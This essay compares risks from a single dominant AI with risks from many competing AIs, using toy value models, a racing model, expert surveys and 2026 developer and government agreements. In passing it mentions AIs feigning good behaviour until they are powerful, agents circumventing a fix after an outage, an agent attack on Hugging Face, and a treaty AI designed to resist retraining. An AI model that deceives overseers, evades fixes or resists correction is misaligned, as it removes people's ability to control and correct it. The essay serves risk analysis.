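A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows when having many AIs helps. Let p be the chance that an AI is aligned, and let m be retention, the share of resources initially aimed at good values that is still aimed at them after competition. If a single AI wins, it controls all resources and keeps its values. If there are many AIs, they start with equal resources, so a fraction p of the total is aimed at good values at first and pm at the end. Resources aimed at anything else are worth nothing, and the best possible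 future is worth 1.

If value is proportional to resources, a single AI gives an expected value of p, while many AIs give pm. Since m can't be greater than 1, many AIs never do better than a single AI.

If value grows as the square root of resources, a quarter of all resources provides half of the possible value. One AI still gives an expected value of p, because it provides either all of the possible value or none. Many AIs give √(pm), which is greater than p exactly when m is greater than p. The table shows the results when m is 0.8.

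| Chance of alignment | How value grows | One AI | Many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | In proportion to resources | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10% | As the square root of resources | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 90% | In proportion to resources | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 90% | As the square root of resources | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In the square-root case, having many AIs works like insurance: people give up the chance of having everything and are almost certain to have something. This is worthwhile when alignment is unlikely, but when alignment is likely, the losses from competition outweigh the benefit of that added security.

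The choice between the two ways of measuring value is partly moral. The proportional rows, where spreading the risk gains nothing, suit someone who thinks twice as many good lives are twice as good. Someone who mainly wants a flourishing human civilisation to exist somewhere, and cares less about its size, should expect returns to diminish at least as fast as the square root.

Even a few AIs provide some insurance. With five AIs and the same figures (p = 0.1, m = 0.8), there is a 59 per cent chance that none is aligned, but the expected value in the square-root case is still 0.18, compared with 0.10 for one AI and 0.28 for a very large number.

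Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people would survive if a critical mass of the AIs were aligned, which is closer to a threshold than to a square root. Suppose people survive if AIs with good values end up with at least 5 per cent of all resources. With p at 0.1 and m at 0.8, these AIs hold 8 per cent, so people are sure to survive with a large population of AIs but have only a 10 per cent chance with a single AI. If the threshold is 10 per cent, people are sure to die with the large population, so the single AI gives them a better chance. When p is 0.9, the aligned AIs hold 72 per cent, which is enough under either threshold, while a single AI still carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. A person who cares only about survival could therefore prefer many AIs even when alignment is likely.

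In the model, value erosion also does the most damage when alignment mostly succeeds, so it is mainly a worry for people who expect alignment to go well. If value is proportional to resources, competition reduces expected value by p(1 − m), which is 0.02 when p is 0.1 and 0.18 when p is 0.9. In a world of many AIs with a 10 per cent chance of alignment, raising that chance by ten percentage points adds 0.08 to the expected value, while raising retention by ten points adds only 0.01. When the chance of alignment is 90 per cent, the same improvement in retention adds 0.09.

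### AIs that fail together

The thought experiment assumes that one AI can be aligned while another isn't. Companies that use similar data and training methods might instead produce AIs that are all aligned or all unaligned. Having more AIs would then not improve the chance of getting an aligned one, and competition would still cause losses. In the square-root case, many AIs would give p√m, or 0.09 in the example, slightly less than the 0.10 from a single AI. The losses from competition might disappear if all the AIs knew that they shared the same good values.

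The AIs' chances of being aligned are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is some chance that the AIs are either all aligned or all unaligned, and that otherwise each is aligned or unaligned independently of the rest. With p at 0.1 and m at 0.8, many AIs are still better than one unless the chance of a shared outcome is above about 95 per cent. With p at 0.5, that threshold falls to about 72 per cent. When alignment is less likely, a smaller chance of independence is enough to favour many AIs.

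### Aligned with whom?

In the model, the chance of alignment is the chance that an AI is aligned with humanity, not with whoever owns it. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator would count as a failure if the dictator's plans for the future were bad enough.

Suppose 90 per cent of AIs do what their owners want, but only half of the owners would use unlimited power well. Then p is 0.45 instead of 0.9. In the square-root case, one AI gives 0.45 and many give 0.60, so many AIs are now the better option, whereas one AI was better at 0.9. The figure for owners is invented, but whatever the true figure is, good engineering makes a single AI more attractive only if people can also trust those who control it.

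Dividing power among owners would also offer little protection to everyone else if the owners all came from the same industry or government and wanted similar things.

### Learning from failures

In the model, every AI arrives at the same moment. In reality, some would arrive later, and people could learn from the early failures. If each AI in the earlier half had a 10 per cent chance of alignment and each in the later half had a 50 per cent chance, the average would be 30 per cent. In the square-root case with m at 0.8, this raises the value of many AIs from 0.28 to 0.49.

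A single project can learn too, by studying its weaker models before it builds one that could take control. For this to work, failures have to happen while people can still see them and recover, and slow progress may help with this more than having many developers. Slow progress wouldn't help if AIs pretended to be well-behaved until they were powerful enough to stop.

Forecasters disagree about how well warnings would protect people. Some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). But people may respond badly to a warning. When OpenAI restarted its tests after the outage in July 2026, its agents took only a day to get around the fix.

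### War

People take the risk of a single AI once, whereas a world of many powers carries a risk of war for as long as it lasts. With p at 0.1, the square-root case gives many AIs 0.28 and one AI 0.10. A 1 per cent chance each year of a war that destroys everything would erase this advantage after about 104 years, and a 0.1 per cent chance would erase it after about 1,040 years. Both periods are very short compared with the future at stake.

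However, the yearly risk might fall if better technology makes agreements easier to reach, as Carlsmith hopes in *Consciousness and Competition*, a ForeCast podcast interview. Optimists also point to a long decline in violence. But better technology makes weapons more destructive too, so fewer wars don't necessarily mean a lower risk of losing everything.

The annual risk of such a war would have to keep falling quickly. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every 50 years, the chance of ever having a war would be about 51 per cent. If it fell to 0.1 per cent and stayed there, a war would eventually be almost certain. Many AIs are therefore much safer if they can make peace permanent, which might require an agreement strong enough to turn the world into a singleton.

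A war could leave one side in control instead of destroying everything. A world of many AIs would then become a world with one, and the war might have selected a ruthless winner. The chance that the winner was aligned could therefore be lower than the original 10 per cent.

### Whether people could change their minds

A world of many powers can still become a singleton later, but a singleton that can stop every challenge never has to give up power. This is a reason to prefer many AIs while people are unsure which world is better, because people can learn more before making an irreversible choice.

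The choice stays open only as long as people with good values have enough power to make it. Under the growth model used earlier, erosion is slow at first, so waiting could do little harm for a long time. But people might not notice when they had waited too long. The worst outcome would combine both dangers, with competition eroding good values and the last victor then making the result permanent.

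A singleton might not keep its values perfectly either. Carlsmith points out that even a being in charge of everything would govern a civilisation in which some patterns of behaviour still spread faster than others. Preventing this everywhere might require what he calls "fractal totalitarianism", control at every level down to the smallest. If a single aligned AI also lost a fifth of its resources to other purposes, its advantage in the proportional case would disappear, since both worlds would be worth 0.08 when p is 0.1.

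He adds that people may not need to suppress all competition. Companies today may compete on price but may not attack one another's factories. An aligned singleton could likewise permit most competition and restrict only the kinds that reward destroying what people value.

### What each end state would be worth

So far, the model has given no value to anything that isn't aimed at good values. That may be too harsh, particularly for worlds shaped by competition. Power-maximisers would need great intelligence and a deep understanding of the universe to build excellent spacecraft. Carlsmith told ForeCast that comparing them to literal locusts is misleading, because locusts don't plan ahead. Cancer also doesn't plan ahead, and it dies with its host.

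Carlsmith takes little comfort from complicated machines, but asks whether the minds running them might be conscious. If any mind that can reason about itself and the world has experiences, then competition can't remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help agents win. If consciousness depends on some particular feature of human brains, competition could easily remove it, as in Bostrom's society of mindless outsourcers. Carlsmith regards the question as open.

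Other valued things look less secure. Pleasure might survive if it comes with getting what one wants, but Carlsmith is more doubtful about this. Cooperation often helps agents compete, so something like friendship could last among equals, but kindness to the weak might not, because they have little to offer in return. Beauty could survive where it accompanies good design, although he notes that missiles aren't very beautiful.

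A competitive world might also be more varied than a universe of paperclips. Agents would have to adapt to one another and could become as diverse as the species in an ecosystem. But they might all arrive at the same best strategy, or cause enormous suffering because doing so made them more productive. Carlsmith suggests people might feel about such a future roughly as they do about nature today, which some admire and others find horrifying.

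A paperclip maximiser would also need intelligent minds while it was expanding. Once it had no rivals, it could keep only the minds it still needed and turn nearly everything else into paperclips. Power-maximisers would need their intelligence for as long as the competition lasted.

Misoptimisation can, however, lead to a much better future than one full of paperclips. In the example with four goods, an AI that gave one good half its proper weight lost very little. What a misoptimising AI preserves depends on the mistake in its objective, so the future it creates could be nearly ideal or completely worthless. In a competitive world, what survives depends on what helps agents win, which is a little easier to predict.

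One defender of the view that competition will keep shaping values expects the resulting AIs to be somewhat like an alien species, because a process similar to the one that produced humans would have produced them. He guesses that a future under their control would on average be 10 per cent as good as one under human control, and thinks people could raise this figure by deliberately creating AIs whose lives are worth living. He also notes that early traits can survive competition. Humans still carry some from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

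If this estimate is right, it changes the model's result. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, that resources lost to competition or held by unaligned competitors are worth 10 per cent of their potential, and that an unaligned single AI produces no value. With p at 0.1 and m at 0.8, many AIs produce a value of 0.17 and one AI produces 0.10. Many AIs would still produce more if those resources were worth only 2.2 per cent of their potential. With p at 0.9, those resources would have to be worth more than 64 per cent of their potential for many AIs to produce more, because a single AI would probably have used them well.

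Which scenario is better depends on how the two kinds of failure differ. If an unaligned single AI also produced a future worth 10 per cent, one AI would again be slightly better, at 0.19 compared with 0.17. If competition produced so much suffering that those resources were worth minus 10 per cent, many AIs would give −0.01, worse than an empty universe.

The 10 per cent figure is one person's intuition, and the comparison with evolution supports it only weakly. Natural selection produced affection in humans, whose ancestors raised helpless young and lived in small groups. Software that copies itself doesn't need parents to raise it, so similar competition could produce very different minds.

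### Whether superintelligent minds would discover what is good

A more hopeful possibility is that very intelligent minds would discover moral truths, just as they would mathematical ones. If these truths also motivated anyone who understood them, a superintelligence might end up doing good whatever its original goals were.

Carlsmith doesn't think this would be enough in a competitive world. He imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes an agent more powerful. Intelligence generally helps agents get mathematics right, but strong enough selection could produce minds that had a blind spot for that branch, or that knew the truth and ignored it. Morality could work the same way. If acting on moral knowledge put an agent at any disadvantage, competition would favour agents that cared about it less.

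If there are moral truths that motivate the minds that discover them, people have slightly more reason for hope about a single AI, because it could act on those truths without falling behind rivals. The winner of a long competition could do the same if it still had some wish to do good. Many philosophers doubt that such truths exist.

### Whether a change of values is a loss

Hanson has questioned whether changed values should count as a disaster. He argues that values have changed throughout history, and that people should expect their descendants, including artificial ones, to have different values. A devout villager in 1300 would probably have found much of modern life wicked, yet few people today think the villager's values should have lasted forever. On this view, much of what looks like value erosion may be ordinary cultural change happening faster.

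Carlsmith replies with a story about fish. Small fish create a middle-sized fish, which eats them. The middle-sized fish must then decide whether to create a big fish. If it values its own life, it should be glad that the process produced it but stop there, even though making bigger fish has worked well for it so far. People can likewise be grateful for the changes that made them without wanting the same process to continue.

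He also points out that the laws that make markets useful, such as those against violence, limit competition. Without those limits, or once people had little wealth to spend, competition might no longer serve human needs.

However, the middle-sized fish judges the future only by its own interests. A big fish could tell the same story and be just as satisfied with how things turned out. To explain why one change is a loss and another is progress, a critic of Hanson needs a standard that doesn't simply favour whoever happens to be alive.

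One such standard is whether people would approve of a change after learning more and thinking carefully. The abolition of slavery would probably pass this test for most people, but the disappearance of all conscious life would not. Competition rewards values that help an agent spread, whether or not anyone would approve of them on reflection. But much past change would fail the test too, since wars and conquest spread many of the values people now hold.

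Carlsmith agrees with part of Hanson's view. He doesn't want to preserve present culture or even human biology, because he thinks people still have much moral progress to make. He also admits that people have learned partly through competition between ideas. He wants to keep some of that openness while preventing the kinds of selection that reward power alone, and says that nobody has yet settled how to balance the two.

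Hanson's argument is a good reason not to treat every change as a loss. It is much less convincing about a future without consciousness, because there would be nobody with new values for the future to go well for.

### What experts expect

Surveys could show which danger specialists take more seriously, but most of them ask different questions. The closest match is now old. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives the results. The researchers had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had caused it:

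- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence, and people lose control of them.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, while "other scenarios" received 20 per cent. The researchers disagreed a lot despite the similar medians, and for every scenario at least one of them gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Most had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

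The single AI was therefore not the researchers' dominant worry even in 2020, and 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field. But no scenario on the list matches value erosion. The third comes closest, but it involves AIs with bad proxy objectives, which could be misoptimisation spread over many systems. Some respondents may have counted erosion under "other scenarios", though the published results don't show how many.

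The question was also unclear. It counted any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this might include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. The survey's creators agreed that they should have explained this better, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

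Specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) most often described a takeover by unaligned AI. Some rejected the assumptions behind that story. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. Overall, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, while 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

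The first belief is reassuring about an AI that seizes power for itself, but not about value erosion, because the machines in the story of the firms were perfectly controllable tools. Field's statements covered AIs that misbehave, but not what competition might do if the AIs obeyed.

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 per cent, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Respondents didn't divide this figure between the two routes, and they interpreted the question in different ways. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. Another said that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

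The summit survey also asked where more effort should go. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on takeovers by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents on average wanted slightly less work on takeovers by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected highly capable AI to arrive after 2032. The question was about additional resources, so the answers don't show that respondents thought a human takeover more likely. Some may have thought too few people were working on it.

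A commenter objected that the organisers had chosen people with similar views and recommended memos in favour of the same priority. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that opinions at the event varied widely. Even so, the sample leaves out people who think existential risk is too unlikely to justify attending a summit on it.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a much broader group of 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power were both among the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm. This suggests that concern about competition extends well beyond people who study existential risk. But the study covered only the five years to 2030 and counted $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, which a single hurricane can cause, so it doesn't show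 that the experts expected competition to destroy most of the future's value.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would lead to the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10 per cent if AI progressed rapidly until 2030 and 2 per cent if progress was slow. The question covered only deaths, so these estimates exclude outcomes in which people live comfortably but slowly lose everything else they value, or in which a single AI leaves people the Earth but wastes the rest of the universe.

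None of these newer surveys separates misoptimisation from value erosion. A useful survey would ask respondents how likely each is, how much of the future's value it would destroy, and whether their answers would change if alignment turned out to be easy.

### Conditions that favour each danger

The table compares a world dominated by one AI, where the main danger is misoptimisation, with a world of many competing AIs, where the main danger is value erosion. Each row assumes other things are equal.

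| Condition | More dangerous world | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is unlikely, the AIs fail independently, and a small share of resources is worth a lot | One AI | A single AI would probably be unaligned, while many would include some that are aligned |
| Alignment is likely and competition is severe | Many AIs | Competition wastes resources that a single AI would probably have used well |
| Value is proportional to resources, and both kinds of failure are worth nothing | Many AIs | Spreading the risk gains nothing, and competition still causes losses |
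| All the AIs share the same flaw | About equal | People have only one chance in either world |
| AIs obey their owners, but few owners would use unlimited power well | One AI | A single bad owner would control everything |
| Early failures are visible and people can recover from them | One AI, if it takes control before people can learn | Later AIs in a world of many could be safer than the first |
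| Destructive wars remain possible indefinitely | Many AIs | Even a small yearly risk adds up |
| Competition preserves consciousness and variety | One AI | The losers' resources would still support something of value |
| Competition rewards causing suffering | Many AIs | The result could be worse than an empty universe |

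## How a remedy for one route can open the other

Competition can make misoptimisation more likely before any AI becomes powerful, because developers who fear losing may release a system they haven't made safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*.

### The racing model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

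The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety. A second number, e, measures enmity. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Teams could reach it gradually, as each cuts safety slightly in response to the others' cuts.

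The equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, they all choose s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk.
- If every team knows every capability, the best team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from these results.

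| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams to the race usually increases the danger. A team with four rivals is less likely to win than a team with one rival, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier. Knowing how capable each team is also increases the danger, because a weak team learns that it needs to take risks and a strong team learns that a rival is close behind.

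As an exception, having more teams lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

In the previous section, having many AIs offered protection because all of them survived and some were aligned. The racing model has only one winner, so extra teams increase competitive pressure without providing that protection.

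Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, and suggest favouring research methods that offer little reward for taking risks. Merging is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, but this remedy for careless racing can make misoptimisation harder to survive. If every team joined a single project and its AI turned out to be misaligned, there would be no outside competitor to resist it.

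### Changing what competition rewards

Value erosion needs a different remedy. Bostrom considers two: preventing ruthless agents from arising, and changing the rules so that ruthlessness no longer pays.

Advanced software could avoid almost all copying errors, but a mind could still become ruthless as it learned, gained new abilities or connected itself to modules from other minds. To prevent this, a society might have to ban all experiments and improvements, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would also be undesirable. Some people probably have ruthless preferences already, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

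He therefore prefers to change the rules. Laws and institutions already help determine which people and organisations flourish, so they could deliberately favour eudaemonic agents. Banning the outsourcing of mental functions would be crude, because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. Taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds would sacrifice less efficiency, since agents would still outsource where the returns were greatest. The society could also leave most non-eudaemonic agents alone and restrict only those that reduced the resources available to eudaemonic ones.

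A country that did this alone would fall behind. Suppose two countries start out equal and one adopts the tax, which slows its growth by 3 per cent. Eudaemonic agents thrive inside its borders, but by the time its rival has doubled in size 100 times, its share of the total has fallen from a half to 11 per cent. Selection that used to act on individual agents now acts on countries. The country must then abandon the tax or become insignificant, which is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton can control evolution.

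His conclusion is weaker if borders are secure, because a slow-growing country would then lose only unclaimed territory.

A singleton that settled space would also have to enforce its laws over enormous distances. Bostrom suggests that it could delay settlement until it could build colonists that wanted to obey its basic laws and to pass this desire on to their successors. It would make its checks on new colonists stricter as technology improved. The remedy for value erosion would then depend on solving the alignment problem almost perfectly for every generation of colonists.

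### The dangers of central control

Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide tyranny. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. To prevent dangerous competition, a government might have to limit reproduction, space travel, technical progress and military power, and suppress new kinds of agent before they grew strong.

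Carlsmith warns that people who favour central control tend to imagine their ideal version of it, but may get something much worse. A world government could be cruel, or incompetent and stop people from learning or trying anything new. It would have no neighbours whose success might reveal its mistakes. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where power-maximisers are concerned.

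The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that even an attempt to create a singleton could cause a catastrophe, because rival states might attack a project they believed was about to take over the world. It also claims that concentrated power has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide. This is a reason for caution, but the evidence comes from states that still had rivals, since no government has ever ruled the whole world.

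Competition could also continue inside a singleton. The most powerful position in the world would attract ruthless people, and the most ruthless might be the most likely to get it. Taxing dangerous agents would work only while the people or machines in charge kept the tax in place.

A small group could also use AI to seize control without relying on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Its members could claim to be saving the world from value erosion, and might believe it, but other people could not reliably check their intentions in advance.

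The model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how trustworthy a singleton would have to be. If 90 per cent of AIs are aligned, competition preserves 80 per cent of the resources aimed at good values, and value is proportional to resources, a world of many AIs is worth 0.72. A singleton would be better only if it had more than a 72 per cent chance of having good values. If value instead grows as the square root of resources, that chance would have to be above 85 per cent.

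### Safeguards that protect every AI

Some writers on multipolar futures have pointed out that many safeguards against takeover by a misaligned AI would also stop an aligned AI from restraining its misaligned rivals. If every company had excellent computer security, for example, a misaligned AI couldn't sabotage other companies' projects, but an aligned AI couldn't disable a dangerous project either. Such safeguards reduce the risk of misoptimisation by one dominant AI, but they make a lasting multipolar world more likely, which increases the risk of value erosion.

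By the same reasoning, a developer who expected any single victor to be bad would have a motive to race even with no hope of winning, because staying close behind the leader would give the leader less time to take control. The Lag-Attack-Defense model supports this, since a shorter lag makes a single victor less likely.

But in the racing model, a close rival makes the leader less careful. If e is 1 and all the teams' capabilities are known, a leader with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one with a lead of 0.1 chooses only 0.1. Together, the two models imply that a close race makes a takeover by one AI less likely but misaligned AI more likely. Restricting a rival's supply of computer chips has the opposite effect, because a longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work but also a better chance of dominating everyone else.

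Some safeguards avoid the paradox. A company that monitors its own AI for signs of deception makes it harder for that AI to seize power, without protecting anyone else's AI. A court can order a company to shut down a dangerous system, so an aligned AI could give evidence to the authorities instead of attacking that system. But no court has enough authority to do this between great powers, so they would need a treaty.

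### Treaties and narrower limits

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how AI might develop, gives an example of such a treaty. The United States has an aligned superintelligence and China has a misaligned one. The two countries agree to build a third AI, Consensus-1, whose most important duty is to enforce the treaty. It must put this duty above any later orders and any attempt to retrain it.

Neither country could then cheat by tampering with Consensus-1, but nobody could correct a mistake in it either. The world would have a singleton on everything the treaty covered. People would also have to trust a machine that a misaligned AI might have helped to design, and they might not be able to check it themselves. An expiry date would allow corrections, but it would also give each side a reason to prepare for the treaty's end.

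Treaties, like proxy objectives, leave things out. How much this matters depends on what the machine enforcing the treaty tries to achieve. If it only prevented a short list of actions, such as building certain weapons, it could leave people free in everything else, but if it tried to make violations as unlikely as possible, it might keep finding reasons to take more control.

Powers might be able to make binding agreements without an enforcer. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Critch and others on programs that can read each other's source code. Each program could cooperate once it had confirmed that the other would do the same. This is much harder with today's AI systems, because nobody can reliably predict what they will do by inspecting their parameters.

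Another way to limit central control is to prohibit only the most dangerous kinds of agent. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested banning power-maximisers, which no bargain can restrain, and allowing agents with any other values. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a few kinds of agent were dangerous. But real agents could be partial power-maximisers, such as a company that makes useful products and also pursues growth for its own sake. Wherever regulators drew the line, agents that were only just permitted might still have an advantage over less power-seeking ones.

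A civilisation that restrained its own competition could also lose to aliens that hadn't restrained theirs. Carlsmith thinks this is a real implication, but he guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach.

Bostrom also suggests a "safety pact" for agents that want to modify their own minds. Before the change, the agent gives someone it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to reverse it if the original agent would have disapproved of the result. This could prevent accidental changes in values without a world government, but it would slow the agent down, as other checks on successors do.

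### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

By the summer of 2026, leading AI developers increasingly thought they might have to slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall too far behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

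In July, 1,224 employees of these companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the leading companies (Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. They wanted the ability to slow down, but the letter didn't commit anyone to using it.

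Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

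Amodei had thought that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he believed that even one or two extra years of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
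3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step and will give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but didn't propose a policy. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

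Permanent evaluators could see much more than METR did in its brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They could also show a company's rivals that it was keeping its promises. If the racing model is right, the evaluators should confirm that the company is careful without revealing how capable its models are. But they can't force a company to stop, and earlier that year Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

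The second step would need help from governments, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways to organise a joint pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another to pause under certain conditions. They could also have a single auditor test all their models, and all pause if any model failed. Or a law could require them to test their models and pause if they found dangerous capabilities. The joint audit would remove much of the advantage of continuing while a rival paused, but only among the companies that took part.

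On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but *Robust Internal Control* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

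Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States had also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. The channel could prevent misunderstandings during a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to avoid letting China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the racing model, restrictions that increased enmity could cancel the safety gained from a longer lead.

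None of these agreements obliges a developer to slow down, though the US government did restrain companies in other ways that year. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. These measures show that a government can act quickly against companies within its reach. But they affected access to finished models, and a company can keep training a model it isn't allowed to release.

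In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of the most advanced AI more generally. He still considered stopping AI development altogether impractical and undesirable.

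Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He doesn't think the better practices justify the race, because he considers even Anthropic's far from adequate.

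The proposed law would reduce the advantage of being careless, which is the main problem in the racing model. It would do much less about value erosion, which can happen even if every AI passes its safety tests.
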